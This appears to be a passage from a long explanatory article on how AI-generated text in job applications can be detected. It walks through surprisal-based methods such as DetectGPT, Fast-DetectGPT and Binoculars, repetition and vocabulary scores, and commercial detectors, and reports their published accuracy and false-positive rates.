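GLTR colours a word green if it ranks in the model's top 10 predictions, yellow in the top 100, red in the top 1,000 and purple beyond that. AI text from 2019 models was mostly green and yellow. In a test on 300 documents, words from outside the top 100 were 2.41 times as frequent in the human texts as in the generated ones. A classifier using the four colour bands reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for one using average probability. Gehrmann and colleagues also asked 35 students to pick out the human-written texts. The students were right 54% of the time without the colours and 72% with them.

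GLTR left the verdict to the reader. GPTZero, which Edward Tian launched in January 2023 while an undergraduate at Princeton, used two scores instead. One was perplexity. The other was burstiness, which compares sentences with each other, on the theory that people vary their sentences more than models do. A simple way to calculate it is

burstiness = standard deviation of the sentences' average surprisals

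Suppose three sentences in one text average 3.0, 3.2 and 3.1 bits, and three in another average 1.5, 5.0 and 2.8. Both texts average 3.1 bits overall, so they have the same perplexity. Their burstiness, which measures how much the sentence averages vary, is 0.08 and 1.44, and only the first text looks machine-written. But a three-sentence screening answer gives only three numbers for calculating burstiness. GPTZero replaced both measures with a trained detector in autumn 2023, so criticisms of perplexity don't necessarily apply to its current product.

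Perplexity and burstiness both still depended on the subject, since an odd topic raises surprisal whoever is writing. DetectGPT, also from January 2023, compares each passage with slightly altered versions of itself:

d = log p(x) − average of log p(altered versions of x)

Here x is the passage and p(x) is the probability that the scoring model gives the whole passage. A second model blanks out about 15% of the words, in two-word spans, and fills the gaps with alternatives. DetectGPT makes about 100 altered versions this way. If a model wrote the passage, the wording usually already has a high probability under that model, so most changes lower the probability. Changes to a person's wording may raise or lower it, and the differences roughly cancel out.

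Suppose a model's letter about an unusual job averages 3.8 bits a word and its altered versions average 4.2, while a person's conventional letter and its altered versions both average 2.5. Perplexity would make the person's letter look more machine-written, because its wording is more predictable. DetectGPT measures how much the average rises when a letter is altered, which is 0.4 bits a word for the model's letter and 0 for the person's, so it ranks the two letters correctly. Mitchell and colleagues reported that DetectGPT reached an AUROC of 0.95 on news articles by the largest of the five models tested, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier method.

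The 100 altered versions made DetectGPT slow, and it lost much of its advantage when the scoring model wasn't the one that wrote the text. On ChatGPT's output, Bao and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.82 for DetectGPT and 0.94 for plain log-probability, the simpler method it was meant to improve on.

Their own method, Fast-DetectGPT, avoids the rewriting. It keeps the passage as it is and asks, at each position, which other words the model might have put there:

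d = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

The mean μ is the average log-probability of the alternative words, and σ measures how much their log-probabilities vary. Bao and colleagues call the result conditional probability curvature. When one model both proposes and scores the alternatives, the top of the fraction is the entropy minus the surprisal at each word, added up over the text. In the example above, the entropy after "I am writing to" was 1.36 bits. "Apply" contributes 1.36 − 1.00, or +0.36, which counts towards AI, while "enquire" contributes 1.36 − 3.32, or −1.96, which counts against it.

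Strict entropy is useful here as a correction to log-probability. On text from five older models, entropy alone had an average AUROC of 0.50, no better than guessing, and log-probability alone had 0.87. Fast-DetectGPT, which combines them, reached 0.99. Its AUROC was 0.96 on ChatGPT's output and 0.91 on GPT-4's. It was also about 340 times faster than DetectGPT, taking four minutes instead of 22 hours on the same job.

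Binoculars, from January 2024, deals directly with the missing prompt. It uses two closely related scoring models and divides one measure by another:

B = log-perplexity / log-cross-perplexity

Binoculars divides a text's log-perplexity by its log-cross-perplexity. The log-perplexity is the average surprisal of the actual words under one model. The log-cross-perplexity is the average cross-entropy between two models' predictions at the same points, so it estimates how surprising a machine's choices would be in that context. A low ratio suggests AI writing, and the original threshold was about 0.90. Fast-DetectGPT, an earlier method, also compares actual with expected surprisal, but it subtracts one from the other and doesn't always use a second model.

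The library sentence averages 3.76 bits. Binoculars would flag it if the cross-entropy at those points were 4.5 bits, giving a ratio of 0.84, but would pass it if the cross-entropy were 3.5 bits, giving a ratio of 1.07. The stock opening, at 0.70 bits, would also pass if the cross-entropy there were only 0.65. Low perplexity therefore no longer guarantees a flag. Binoculars scored the capybara text 0.73, correctly indicating AI, while DetectGPT classed it as human.

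Binoculars can still flag memorised text as AI-written. Hans and colleagues scored 11 famous texts, and three fell on the AI side of the threshold, with the US Constitution scoring lowest at 0.76. They reply that a model could well have produced such text. That is true, but it does little to help someone whose own words happen to match a familiar source.

Hans and colleagues also changed how researchers reported results by measuring detection with the false-positive rate fixed at 0.01%. They argued that AUROC gives too little information about the most harmful errors. At that fixed rate, they reported that Binoculars detected over 90% of samples from ChatGPT and other models across a range of document types.

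These accuracy figures apply to the models and texts used in tests at the time. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark that GPTZero cites in its marketing, had already tested 12 detectors on a much wider range of material. It contains over 6 million generated texts from 11 models in eight kinds of writing. Detectors failed easily when the text came from an unfamiliar model or when someone changed the sampling settings, for example by adding a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse words. Because the penalty steers the model away from its most likely words, it tends to raise the surprisal that the detector relies on. RAID is now more than two years old, so its original rankings are weak evidence of how well detectors work on the models applicants use today.

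### Results from 2026

In the most demanding recent test, *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026), 23 model versions rewrote 4,000 scientific abstracts published between 2009 and 2018. The versions came from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba and dated from June 2023 to August 2026. Each model reduced an abstract to bullet points, then expanded the points into a new abstract. Applicants do something similar when they give a chatbot a list of achievements and ask for a letter.

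The researchers ran four freely available detectors on 3,955 of the abstracts and their rewrites: Fast-DetectGPT, Binoculars, and two older trained classifiers, RADAR and a 2019 detector from OpenAI. They set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of a separate set of 5,000 human-written abstracts.

| Detector | Median detection rate | Highest rate for any version | Median AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
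| Fast-DetectGPT | 4.3% | 20.2% | 0.65 |
| Binoculars | 2.5% | 30.3% | 0.67 |
| RADAR | 0.5% | 17.0% | 0.60 |
| OpenAI's 2019 detector | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.55 |

Every detector missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites from every model version. Flagging abstracts at random would catch 1% of the rewrites at the same false positive rate, so a median of 2.5% is only slightly better than chance, and the two trained classifiers did worse than chance. A looser threshold would catch more rewrites but flag more human abstracts. The AUROC figures, which do not depend on a threshold, are also poor.

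Rewriting is probably part of the reason the detection rates were so low. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars each caught only 0.1% of the rewrites by GPT-4, whereas Hans and colleagues had reported catching about 90% of GPT-4's answers in a different collection. GPT-4 was the oldest version in the test, so the results don't fully support the explanation that newer models write less predictably. A rewritten abstract keeps the original's technical content, which is hard for a scoring model to predict without the original. Some of these published abstracts may also have been in the scoring models' training data, which would make the human versions look unusually predictable.

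The rewrites differed from the originals in ways that software could detect, but the predictability scores missed most of the difference. When Nakajima and Mizuno trained a classifier on one version's rewrites, it typically caught more than 99% of that version's other rewrites at the same false-positive setting.

Detectors do better on unedited AI text. In May 2026, Anand and colleagues compared seven detectors on human writing and on output directly from eight post-trained models, in five genres. The table shows the share of texts each detector classified correctly, overall and on college essays, the genre closest to a cover letter.

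| Detector | Overall | College essays |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 98.2% | 100% |
| GPTZero | 90.9% | 99.4% |
| ImBD | 89.7% | 80.0% |
| Originality.ai | 89.7% | 95.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| Binoculars | 81.5% | 93.8% |
| RAIDAR | 54.2% | 50.0% |

Originality.ai, Pangram and GPTZero are commercial detectors. ImBD adapts a scoring model to the style of machine text. RAIDAR, which is unrelated to RADAR, has a model rewrite each text and measures how much the text changes. On essays, Binoculars came within about six percentage points of the best commercial detectors, although it was not trained on any labelled texts.

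Those percentages combine both kinds of error, so they don't show how many human writers a detector would flag, but Anand and colleagues report that Fast-DetectGPT flagged human text more often than the better detectors did. The overall column also makes every detector except RAIDAR look better than a plain average of the five genres would. Those detectors all scored lower on scientific abstracts than they did overall, with Fast-DetectGPT at 40% and Binoculars at 50%. The AI texts came from fairly small open models, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, while many applicants use much stronger ones.

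### The case for using these scores

Fast-DetectGPT is inexpensive to run because it needs only one pass through a model that is small by current standards. An employer could run it on its own computers without sending applicants' letters to another company. Anyone with the same scoring model can repeat the calculation and get the same number, whereas a commercial detector's scores may change when the vendor updates it.

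An employer can also inspect the surprisal of every word, much as GLTR shows with colours, to see whether a low average comes from the applicant's account of a previous job or from "I look forward to hearing from you". But Hans and colleagues describe Binoculars as a black box because it doesn't explain its result on a particular text, and a recruiter who checks the arithmetic may still not know why the wording is predictable.

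Statistical detectors don't need labelled examples of AI-written applications, which are hard to collect when applicants don't say how they wrote them. An employer still needs some letters known to be written by people, in the same format and for similar jobs, to learn how human-written letters usually score.

The scores are most useful for text pasted unchanged from a chatbot, but light editing does not necessarily hide AI writing completely. Mitchell and colleagues imitated human revision by replacing random five-word stretches of AI news articles with another model's wording. DetectGPT's AUROC stayed above 0.8 with nearly a quarter of the text replaced, although accuracy fell as the changes increased. The test used a model from before ChatGPT, and the replacement words were also machine-generated, so an applicant's own edits might disguise the text more.

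## Scoring repetition and stock phrasing

Repetition scores are simpler than surprisal because most of them need no language model. Software counts words, sentences or grammatical patterns in the text, and a reader using a checklist looks for roughly the same things.

### Five scores for one passage

This invented passage could come from any cover letter:

> I am confident that my experience will help your team. I have managed a busy rota and I have trained new volunteers. I am confident that my background will support your organisation. I would welcome the chance to discuss this.

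| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | 29 different words ÷ 40 words | 0.73 |
| Variety of four-word sequences | 35 different sequences ÷ 37 sequences | 0.95 |
| Compression ratio (simplified) | 226 characters ÷ 206 characters | 1.10 |
| Variation in sentence length | Standard deviation of 10, 12, 10 and 8 words | 1.4 words |
| Longest repeated part-of-speech sequence | Sentences 1 and 3 | 10 words |

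The type-token ratio falls when a writer reuses words, and this writer uses "I" five times. The sequence score falls when runs of four words repeat. Two runs occur twice here, "I am confident that" and "am confident that my". *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) describes a fuller version that adds the ratios for runs of one, two, three and four words. The passage scores 3.46 out of a possible 4.

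Compression programs such as gzip shrink a file by replacing repeated strings with short references, so repetitive text shrinks more. The compression ratio is the original size divided by the compressed size. In the table, a two-character marker replaces the second "I am confident that my", which saves 20 characters. Gzip also replaces shorter repeats and uses fewer bits for common letters, so its figure would differ from the table's.

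Part-of-speech software labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. The first and third sentences differ in three of their ten words, but their grammar matches throughout because "will help your team" and "will support your organisation" have the same structure.

Some checklists, including VU Amsterdam's *ALP Guide* for university teachers, use "burstiness" to mean variation in sentence length. This score can easily be misleading. Both sentences of the unaided library paragraph above have 26 words, so their variation is zero. Correcting the grammar splits one of them and raises the variation to 6.2 words. The paragraph a model generated from the advert alone has a variation of 3 words. A rule that treats uniform sentence length as a sign of AI would rank the unaided paragraph as the most suspicious of the three.

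### Why longer texts look more repetitive

The type-token ratio of the cover-letter passage falls from 1.00 over the first 10 words to 0.85 over the first 20 and 0.73 over all 40. To keep it at 0.73 for another 200 words, the applicant would have to introduce 145 new words while still needing "I", "my" and "the" in almost every sentence. A full letter will therefore nearly always score lower than a short screening answer by the same person.

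This problem affects published comparisons too. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), human peer reviews had a type-token ratio of 0.73 and reviews by 12 models had ratios of 0.57 to 0.70. The paper presents this as evidence that the models' vocabulary is less diverse, but the human reviews averaged 155 words and the models' averaged 194 to 516. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found the opposite for whole research papers, with ratios of 0.43 for model-written papers and 0.26 for human ones, but there the model-written papers were shorter. In both studies the shorter texts had higher ratios, so length could explain much of either result.

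Scores based on longer sequences also vary with text length. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, human-written news articles averaging 452 words scored 2.64 out of 4 for sequence variety, while their first three sentences scored 3.04.

One remedy is to cut every text to the same length. Another is to score fixed-size blocks and average the results, but this misses repetition across blocks. The cover-letter passage averages 0.95 when split into four 10-word blocks, because its two "I am confident" openings fall in different blocks. Researchers often use blocks of 100 words or more. A 250-word letter contains only two full 100-word blocks, and a 60-word screening answer contains none.

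### Grammatical habits that models share

Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, looked for repeated grammar across whole collections. They defined a syntactic template as a part-of-speech sequence that recurs at least a set number of times in a collection. They labelled every word by part of speech, found the most common sequences and counted the texts that contained at least one. For summaries of film reviews, an average of 95% of the models' texts contained a six-word template, compared with an average of 38% for human writing, which included both people's summaries and the reviews they summarised.

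Length again accounts for part of the gap, since a longer summary is more likely to contain a template. Per word, GPT-4o used templates at almost the same rate as the people who wrote summaries (0.041 against 0.040), although several other models used them much more. Shaib and colleagues do not claim that templates can be used to detect AI text.

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, used a better-matched comparison. They took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of thousands of human texts, including news, fiction and academic writing. They had six models continue the first passage in the same style, then compared each continuation with the person's own second passage. GPT-4o used present participial clauses at 5.3 times the human rate. The library paragraph that a model drafted from notes ends with one, "ensuring that the children's desk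 closed only once". GPT-4o also used 2.1 times as many nominalisations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "cancellations" in the reworded paragraph.

These effects are large. Cohen's d, here the average difference within pairs divided by the standard deviation of those differences, was 1.38 for participial clauses and 1.23 for nominalisations. If the differences followed a bell curve, a d of 1.38 would mean that GPT-4o used more participial clauses than the person in about 92% of pairs. But an employer has no human version of the applicant's letter to compare it with.

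Reinhart and colleagues trained a classifier on 66 such features. It misclassified 9.8% of the human passages as AI, even though each passage was about twice as long as a typical cover letter. Related classifiers were much less accurate on scientific abstracts, a genre they had not been trained on. The researchers say they are not proposing another detector.

### From a large collection to one letter

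Averages over thousands of texts can reveal small changes because individual quirks largely cancel out, which doesn't happen in a single letter. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14,262 papers from a conference on human–computer interaction. Average word length rose by 5% between 2021–23 and 2024–26. The effect size implies that a random later paper had longer words on average than a random earlier one about 80% of the time. The rise seems to have begun slightly before authors could have used ChatGPT, so AI is unlikely to be the whole cause.

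Average word length increased by about 0.27 letters, which adds about 67 letters to a 250-word cover letter. An applicant could add as many by replacing ten average words with words as long as "organisation", and a cover letter for a job in administration or telecommunications may need more than ten words of that length.

Scoring vocabulary has the same problem. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) tracked 31 words associated with AI in the abstracts of engineering articles. From March 2023 to the end of 2025, the words appeared 82% more often than their earlier trend predicted, which is strong evidence that writing in the field had changed. But 33% of the abstracts published before ChatGPT's release already contained at least one of the words, compared with 54% afterwards. A rule that flagged any abstract with a listed word would have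 wrongly flagged about a third of the older abstracts, which averaged only 176 words, partly because the list includes ordinary words such as "significant" and "robust". Cokyasar warns that the measures cannot label an individual article.

### How researchers find words like "delve"

Most evidence about AI's favourite words comes from a method called excess vocabulary, which estimates how often a word would have appeared if its earlier trend had continued. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, applied it to 14 million biomedical abstracts. They projected each word's frequency in 2021–22 forward to 2024 and compared the result with what happened:

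frequency ratio = observed share of abstracts ÷ expected share

frequency gap = observed share − expected share

The ratio of actual to expected frequency highlights rare words such as "delves", which appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. Common words show up more clearly in the gap between the two frequencies. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 4.5 percentage points higher than expected, which suggests that at least 4.5% of abstracts were written with a model's help. Combining many words raised that minimum to about 10%.

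Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, improved the estimate. In December 2025, 50% of the abstracts they studied contained the word "these", against an expected 33%. A model can raise that share only by adding the word to abstracts that would otherwise have lacked it, so the minimum becomes

minimum AI-assisted share = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected)

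Dividing 0.17 by 0.67 gives about 25%. Using a large set of words and the papers' full text, they estimated that 89% of biomedical papers showed signs of AI assistance by that month.

The word "these" in an abstract is still poor evidence of AI, because about two-thirds of the abstracts that contain it would have done so without AI. Rarer words are more informative. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) attributes 97% of the appearances of "underscore" in one publisher's 2025 abstracts to the influence of language models. But only 2.5% of the abstracts contained the word, so a search for it would miss nearly all AI-assisted writing. These percentages apply only to scientific abstracts, so an employer would need to know how often job applicants used each word before ChatGPT.

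### Why word lists go out of date

In the same publisher's abstracts, "delve" fell from 0.3% in 2024 to 0.1% in 2025, and "crucial" fell from 9.9% to 7.9%, while "enhance" rose from 8.9% to 11.6%. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) searched for the small set of common words that best separated recent abstracts from those of 2022. For 2024 the set was "enhance", "employ", "address", "impact", "utilize" and "within". For 2025 it was "enhance", "offer", "demonstrate", "address" and "insight", so only "enhance" and "address" were in both sets.

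Part of the reason is that newer models have stopped using "delve" and "intricate", according to *Beyond Via* (2026). People also react to lists of these words. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that "delve" became less common in scientific abstracts soon after commentators pointed it out in early 2024, while "significant", which was less notorious, kept becoming more common. They suggest that some authors had begun selecting from or editing the models' output.

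People also pick up words that ChatGPT uses often. Kosch and colleagues cite research that found these words becoming more common in unscripted speech on academic podcasts. VU Amsterdam notes that some writers now use the em dash deliberately, while others avoid it for fear that their writing will look machine-generated. Holzwarth and colleagues consider it unclear whether copying or avoidance has the stronger effect.

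Both reactions make a published word list less useful to an employer. An applicant who uses AI carefully can search for "delve" and delete it. Listed words may also appear in an application written without AI, if the applicant has read a lot of AI prose. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) recommends publishing word-frequency tables that others can use to make new lists as models change.

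### Checklists that contradict each other

The Australian Public Service Commission's *How to spot an AI applicant* lists varied vocabulary "without any repetition or redundancy" as a possible sign of AI. VU Amsterdam's list of signs includes repetitive vocabulary and repetitive sentence structure. A recruiter who used both lists could suspect an applicant either for repeating words or for avoiding repetition.

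The Commission's other signs include correct grammar, relevant keywords and specific, detailed examples, which a good application should also have. It concedes that there is no definitive way to detect an AI applicant. Its article cites no research for the list and ends, "Did you realise this article was produced by AI?" VU Amsterdam does cite research, but warns that the tendencies on its list are not a way to detect misuse.

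Research results also conflict. *Human vs. LLM Creativity* measured vocabulary variety with a score designed to be less sensitive to length. In one group of texts with a similar style, the models' writing averaged 191 and the human writing averaged 97. Kosch and colleagues found that vocabulary within conference papers became 18.9% more varied on the same measure, and that sentence lengths became no more uniform. But *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that people used a wider range of words and phrases than models did. The phrase "one of the most" appeared 2,787 times in its model texts and 870 times in its human texts.

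Much of this conflict probably comes from measuring variety within one text in some cases and across many texts in others. A chatbot could write 100 cover letters that each avoid repeating an adjective, but still put "unwavering" in all of them. A reader would notice that repetition only by comparing the letters.

The evidence closest to job applications comes from graduate admissions. *GPT vs. Llama2*, by Martinez, Weiss and colleagues, compares 1,552 statements of intent and 3,841 recommendation letters from before ChatGPT's release with counterparts written by two older models. The human statements contained 35,641 different words, while GPT-3.5's contained 5,593. "Aligns" appeared 39 times in the human statements and 1,266 times in GPT-3.5's. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the researchers generated the prompts from templates and gave the model only a few facts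 about each applicant. When GPT-3.5 instead revised the real statements, the results contained 18,702 different words, about half the human figure.

### Why people's applications are formulaic too

Many applicants learn to write a cover letter from a sample letter on a website or from a careers service. These samples usually name the job first, then link the applicant's experience to it and close by welcoming an interview. Applicants who follow the same sample produce similar sentences in the same order, much as they would if they used the same chatbot.

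Selection criteria add more repetition. If a form asks for evidence of "the ability to manage competing priorities", many applicants will begin with some version of "I have demonstrated the ability to" so that the assessor can see which criterion they are addressing. One person can end up using the same opening six times on a form with six criteria. Careers advisers also often recommend a fixed order for each answer, such as situation, task, action and result.

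Some wording also comes from the advert. A sensible applicant to the food bank in the earlier example would use "organised", "confident" and "rota". A repetition score doesn't account for words repeated to follow instructions.

No study in this literature measures how often syntactic templates occur in job applications, but Shaib and colleagues measured them in another formulaic genre, systematic reviews of medical evidence. Templates appeared in 83% of the human-written reviews and an average of 88% of the models' reviews, a gap of five percentage points, compared with 57 for film reviews. Per word, seven of the nine models used fewer templates than the human writers. Cover letters seem likely to resemble medical reviews more than film reviews in this respect, and if they do, template counts will separate human and AI letters poorly.

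### Comparing applicants' letters with each other

Since models repeat themselves across texts, comparing letters for the same job makes more sense than looking for repetition inside one. This idea has some general support. Zhivar Sourati and colleagues analysed more than 880,000 texts and found that language models are making writing styles more similar, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Kosch and colleagues, however, found that conference papers shared more phrases from 2021 onwards but had returned to the historical norm by 2026.

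A fair comparison has to control for the number of letters as well as their length, because more letters mean more chances for a match. Kosch and colleagues drew 25 papers from each year, cut each to its first 2,000 words, counted the four-word sequences that papers shared, and averaged the results over 60 random draws. An employer with old records could do the same with 25 letters from 2019 and 25 from this year, for similar jobs, after removing any phrases taken from the adverts. A rise in shared sequences would suggest that more applicants now rely on common sources, but it wouldn't identify those applicants or show whether the source was a chatbot.

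Searching for suspicious pairs is riskier. A set of 300 letters contains 44,850 pairs. If two unrelated applicants had a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing some long phrase by accident, the search would find about 45 pairs that did. Two applicants might also share a phrase because they saw the same careers adviser.

Shared content is more informative than shared phrasing. Martinez and colleagues noticed that Llama 2 repeatedly invented similar charity work for different applicants, often involving donors. If several strangers describe the same unusual project in similar words, the employer has good reason to ask each of them about it. A letter that a model wrote from one person's real notes would probably share no such details with other letters, so this check would miss it.

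### Comparing a letter with the applicant's supervised writing

An employer can also ask shortlisted applicants to write something under supervision and compare it with their letters. This avoids judging everyone against an average writer, so someone who writes long, formal sentences in both pieces doesn't seem suspicious just for that.

Comparing an applicant's letter with a supervised writing sample requires a measure of how much one person's writing normally varies. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) scaled the differences between models and people by the variation between two consecutive passages of human text. Suppose an applicant's sentences average 22 words in the letter and 16 in the supervised sample. If the averages typically differ by five words when one person writes both pieces unaided, a gap of six is very weak evidence that the letter was written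 with AI.

Consecutive passages from one document probably understate how much one person's writing normally varies, because the writer has the same subject and the same amount of time for both. An applicant may revise a cover letter for days but have only 40 minutes for the supervised task. A better baseline would come from people known to have written both a cover letter and a supervised task without AI, such as staff volunteers.

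Even a large mismatch can't show that a model wrote the letter. A friend may have edited it, or the applicant may write badly under time pressure. A close match is also weak evidence of unaided writing, since an applicant can give a chatbot old work to imitate. The models that Reinhart and colleagues tested imitated poorly, keeping their usual grammatical patterns even when given 500 words of a person's prose, but current models may do better.

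The supervised sample is more useful as a direct test of the applicant's writing. If the job requires good unaided writing, the employer can assess the sample without working out who wrote the letter.

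## Trained detectors, AI models and human readers as alternatives

Surprisal and repetition scores measure features that someone has chosen in advance. Developers of a trained detector don't have to choose the features themselves, because training automatically adjusts a neural network until its output matches the "human" or "AI" labels on the training texts as closely as possible. An employer can also ask a general AI model or an experienced reader to judge the letter.

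### How developers build a trained detector

Developers usually start with a language model already trained on a large body of text. They replace the part that predicts words with one that gives the probability that AI wrote the text, then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on labelled examples. Nakajima and Mizuno, whose tests of off-the-shelf detectors appear above, also built their own detectors by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a small language model, on 3,164 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT and one AI rewrite of each.

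Training reduces an error measure called the loss. For a single text,

loss = −log₂(probability given to the correct label)

The detector's training loss is the surprisal formula again, applied to a label instead of a word. Suppose a person wrote a letter and the detector gives it a 90% chance of being AI. The correct label, "human", had a probability of 0.1, so the loss is 3.32 bits and training changes the network noticeably. If the detector gives the letter a 1% chance instead, the loss is only 0.01 bits and training changes almost nothing.

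Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, credit the accuracy of an early version of Pangram mainly to how they chose its training examples. If the human examples were mostly restaurant reviews and the AI examples mostly essays, a network could score well just by learning to tell reviews from essays. They therefore had a model write a "mirror" of each human text, on the same subject and about the same length. For a review, the prompt gave the business name, star rating and word count. For a student essay, they asked the model for a suitable title and then for an essay with that title. They also removed openings such as "Sure, here is an essay", which would have revealed that a model wrote the text. A developer could do the same for job applications by pairing a cover letter from 2019 with a model's letter for the same job.

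Adding more pairs stopped helping at about 40,000 examples per genre, and accuracy stayed below 98% even with 100,000. By then most texts were easy for the network to classify, so their loss was close to zero. Emi and Spero then used a technique called hard negative mining. They ran the detector over millions of human texts, picked out some that it wrongly flagged, had a model write a mirror of each, and retrained the detector on the enlarged collection. They repeated this until the detector stopped improving. On about 4 million human texts held back from training, the false-positive rate fell from 2.29% to 0.02%.

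Pangram's detector works best on the kinds of writing its developers have collected. More than half of its 28 million human training texts were business and product reviews, and none of the ten categories was job applications. In one test, Emi and Spero left all email out of the training data, and the detector wrongly flagged 0.8% of the emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company. After they trained it on most of those emails, it made no errors on the 1,000 they had held back. Pangram has released several new versions since 2024, and its training data may now include cover letters. But a very low error rate on reviews and news doesn't guarantee the same rate on a kind of writing the detector wasn't trained on.

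### What GPTZero measures now

GPTZero began with perplexity and burstiness, and some descriptions of it are out of date. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tested three commercial detectors in 2026, writes that GPTZero relies on both measures. But in the company's own paper, *GPTZero*, Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe a deep-learning classifier trained on labelled texts. They chose this approach because such classifiers do better than perplexity-style methods on texts similar to their training data. They mention perplexity when discussing other detectors, and they limit it when generating disguised AI text for training, to keep the altered sentences fluent. They don't list it as an input to the detector.

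The exact architecture is secret, so outsiders can't rule out that the network uses some measure of predictability. Still, a technical paper by the developers is better evidence than one line in a methods section by other researchers.

The classifier gives each document probabilities for three labels (human, AI and mixed) and gives each sentence a probability of being AI. Training reduces both kinds of error together:

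total loss = document loss + α × sentence loss

The number α controls how much the sentence labels count. The "mixed" label avoids an ambiguity of two-label detectors, where a score of 50% could mean either that AI wrote half the letter or that the detector is unsure about all of it.

GPTZero divides the "AI" label into three subtypes: text that a model wrote, AI text that a model then rephrased, and "polished" text, which a person wrote and a model then improved for grammar, spelling, formatting or clarity. An applicant who asked a chatbot to tidy a letter could therefore get an "AI" label, and a recruiter would have to check the subtype to see that a person wrote the original.

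In the company's test on 4,631 polished texts, the detector gave 90% the correct subtype and labelled 4% human. Adam and colleagues' definition of polished text leaves out documents that the model had hardly changed, so the 90% doesn't apply to an application in which AI only added a few commas. The 90% is also much higher than the 38% of reworded older abstracts that GPTZero flagged in Karr and colleagues' study above, although the two tests used different texts and counting methods.

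### Results on résumés and short texts

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) reports the independent test closest to hiring. It used 1,992 human passages written before 2020, including 192 from real résumés. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each wrote a version of every passage with the same content and structure but different wording. The table shows how often three commercial detectors wrongly flagged the human originals.

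| Genre | Average length in words | Pangram | Originality.ai | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 80 | 0.50% | 1.70% | 2.38% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 | 0.75% | 2.18% | 1.00% |
| Blogs | 199 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.50% |
| News | 460 | 0.08% | 0.26% | 1.00% |
| Résumés | 790 | 0.00% | 0.13% | 0.00% |
| Novels | 967 | 0.00% | 0.25% | 0.45% |

All three detectors also caught every AI-written résumé. This is encouraging for employers, but the résumé passages were several times as long as a typical cover letter. Even zero false positives in 192 human résumés is compatible with a true false-positive rate of about 1.5%. Jabarian and Imas also set a separate threshold for each detector and genre using the same texts on which they reported errors, which makes every detector look somewhat better than it would on new documents.

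They also tried a single threshold of 0.5 for all genres. Pangram flagged none of the human passages, while Originality.ai flagged 0.1% and GPTZero 0.7%. Pangram missed 1.3% to 2.7% of the AI passages, depending on the model that wrote them, and GPTZero missed 0.3% to 2.9%. Originality.ai missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4, compared with at most about 4% when thresholds were tuned to each genre. An employer who uses 0.5 could therefore get much weaker results from the same software.

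Error rates were highest on the shortest texts, but these were all consumer reviews, so the table doesn't show whether length or genre was responsible. Jabarian and Imas also tested passages of under 50 words, about the length of a short screening answer. Pangram wrongly flagged 1.9% of the Amazon reviews and 2.5% of the restaurant reviews, and GPTZero flagged 3.0% and 3.3%. Originality.ai rejected some passages as too short. These rates come from only about 160 human passages, and none of the published results at that length are for résumés. Pangram has since set its 75-word minimum, which would exclude many screening answers.

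Training doesn't guarantee a good detector. Jabarian and Imas tested a free classifier trained on the output of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 95% of the human-written passages as AI-generated.

Larger tests of Pangram 4, released in July 2026, also found very few errors on human text. *Pangram 4 Technical Report*, by Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues (2026), gives a false-positive rate of 0.0041%, or about one text in 24,000. An outside study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), tested the same version on 20,100 web pages from a control period when its authors expected no AI text, and Pangram flagged two as AI. Few of those pages were probably cover letters, but Pangram's low false-positive rate evidently isn't limited to texts the company selected.

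### AI text that imitates a particular writer

Most tests of detectors use AI text from simple prompts, but an applicant can also ask a chatbot to copy a personal style. Epoch AI tested detectors on both kinds of AI text, using the versions available in June 2026. The test included 495 human passages of about 500 words by 99 established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all published before 2022. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 297 passages after reading five samples by one of these authors, and another 297 on the same topics from a prompt of a few words.

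| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| AI passages from a plain prompt missed | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| AI imitations missed | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| AI imitations of scientific writing missed | 25% | 24% | 29% |

Epoch AI counted a passage as detected only if the verdict was a clear "AI". If "mixed" also counts, Pangram missed 6% of the imitations and GPTZero missed 9%. Neither tool labeled any human passage "mixed", so the broader definition added no false positives in this test. Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false positives were fiction.

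Scientific imitations were much harder to catch than fictional ones, and Pangram missed 16 of the 33 written by Gemini. Epoch AI didn't test cover letters, but they are formal and conventional, so the results for them may be closer to those for scientific prose than to those for short stories. To have a model imitate their style, applicants would need to supply samples of their earlier writing, which most recent graduates have.

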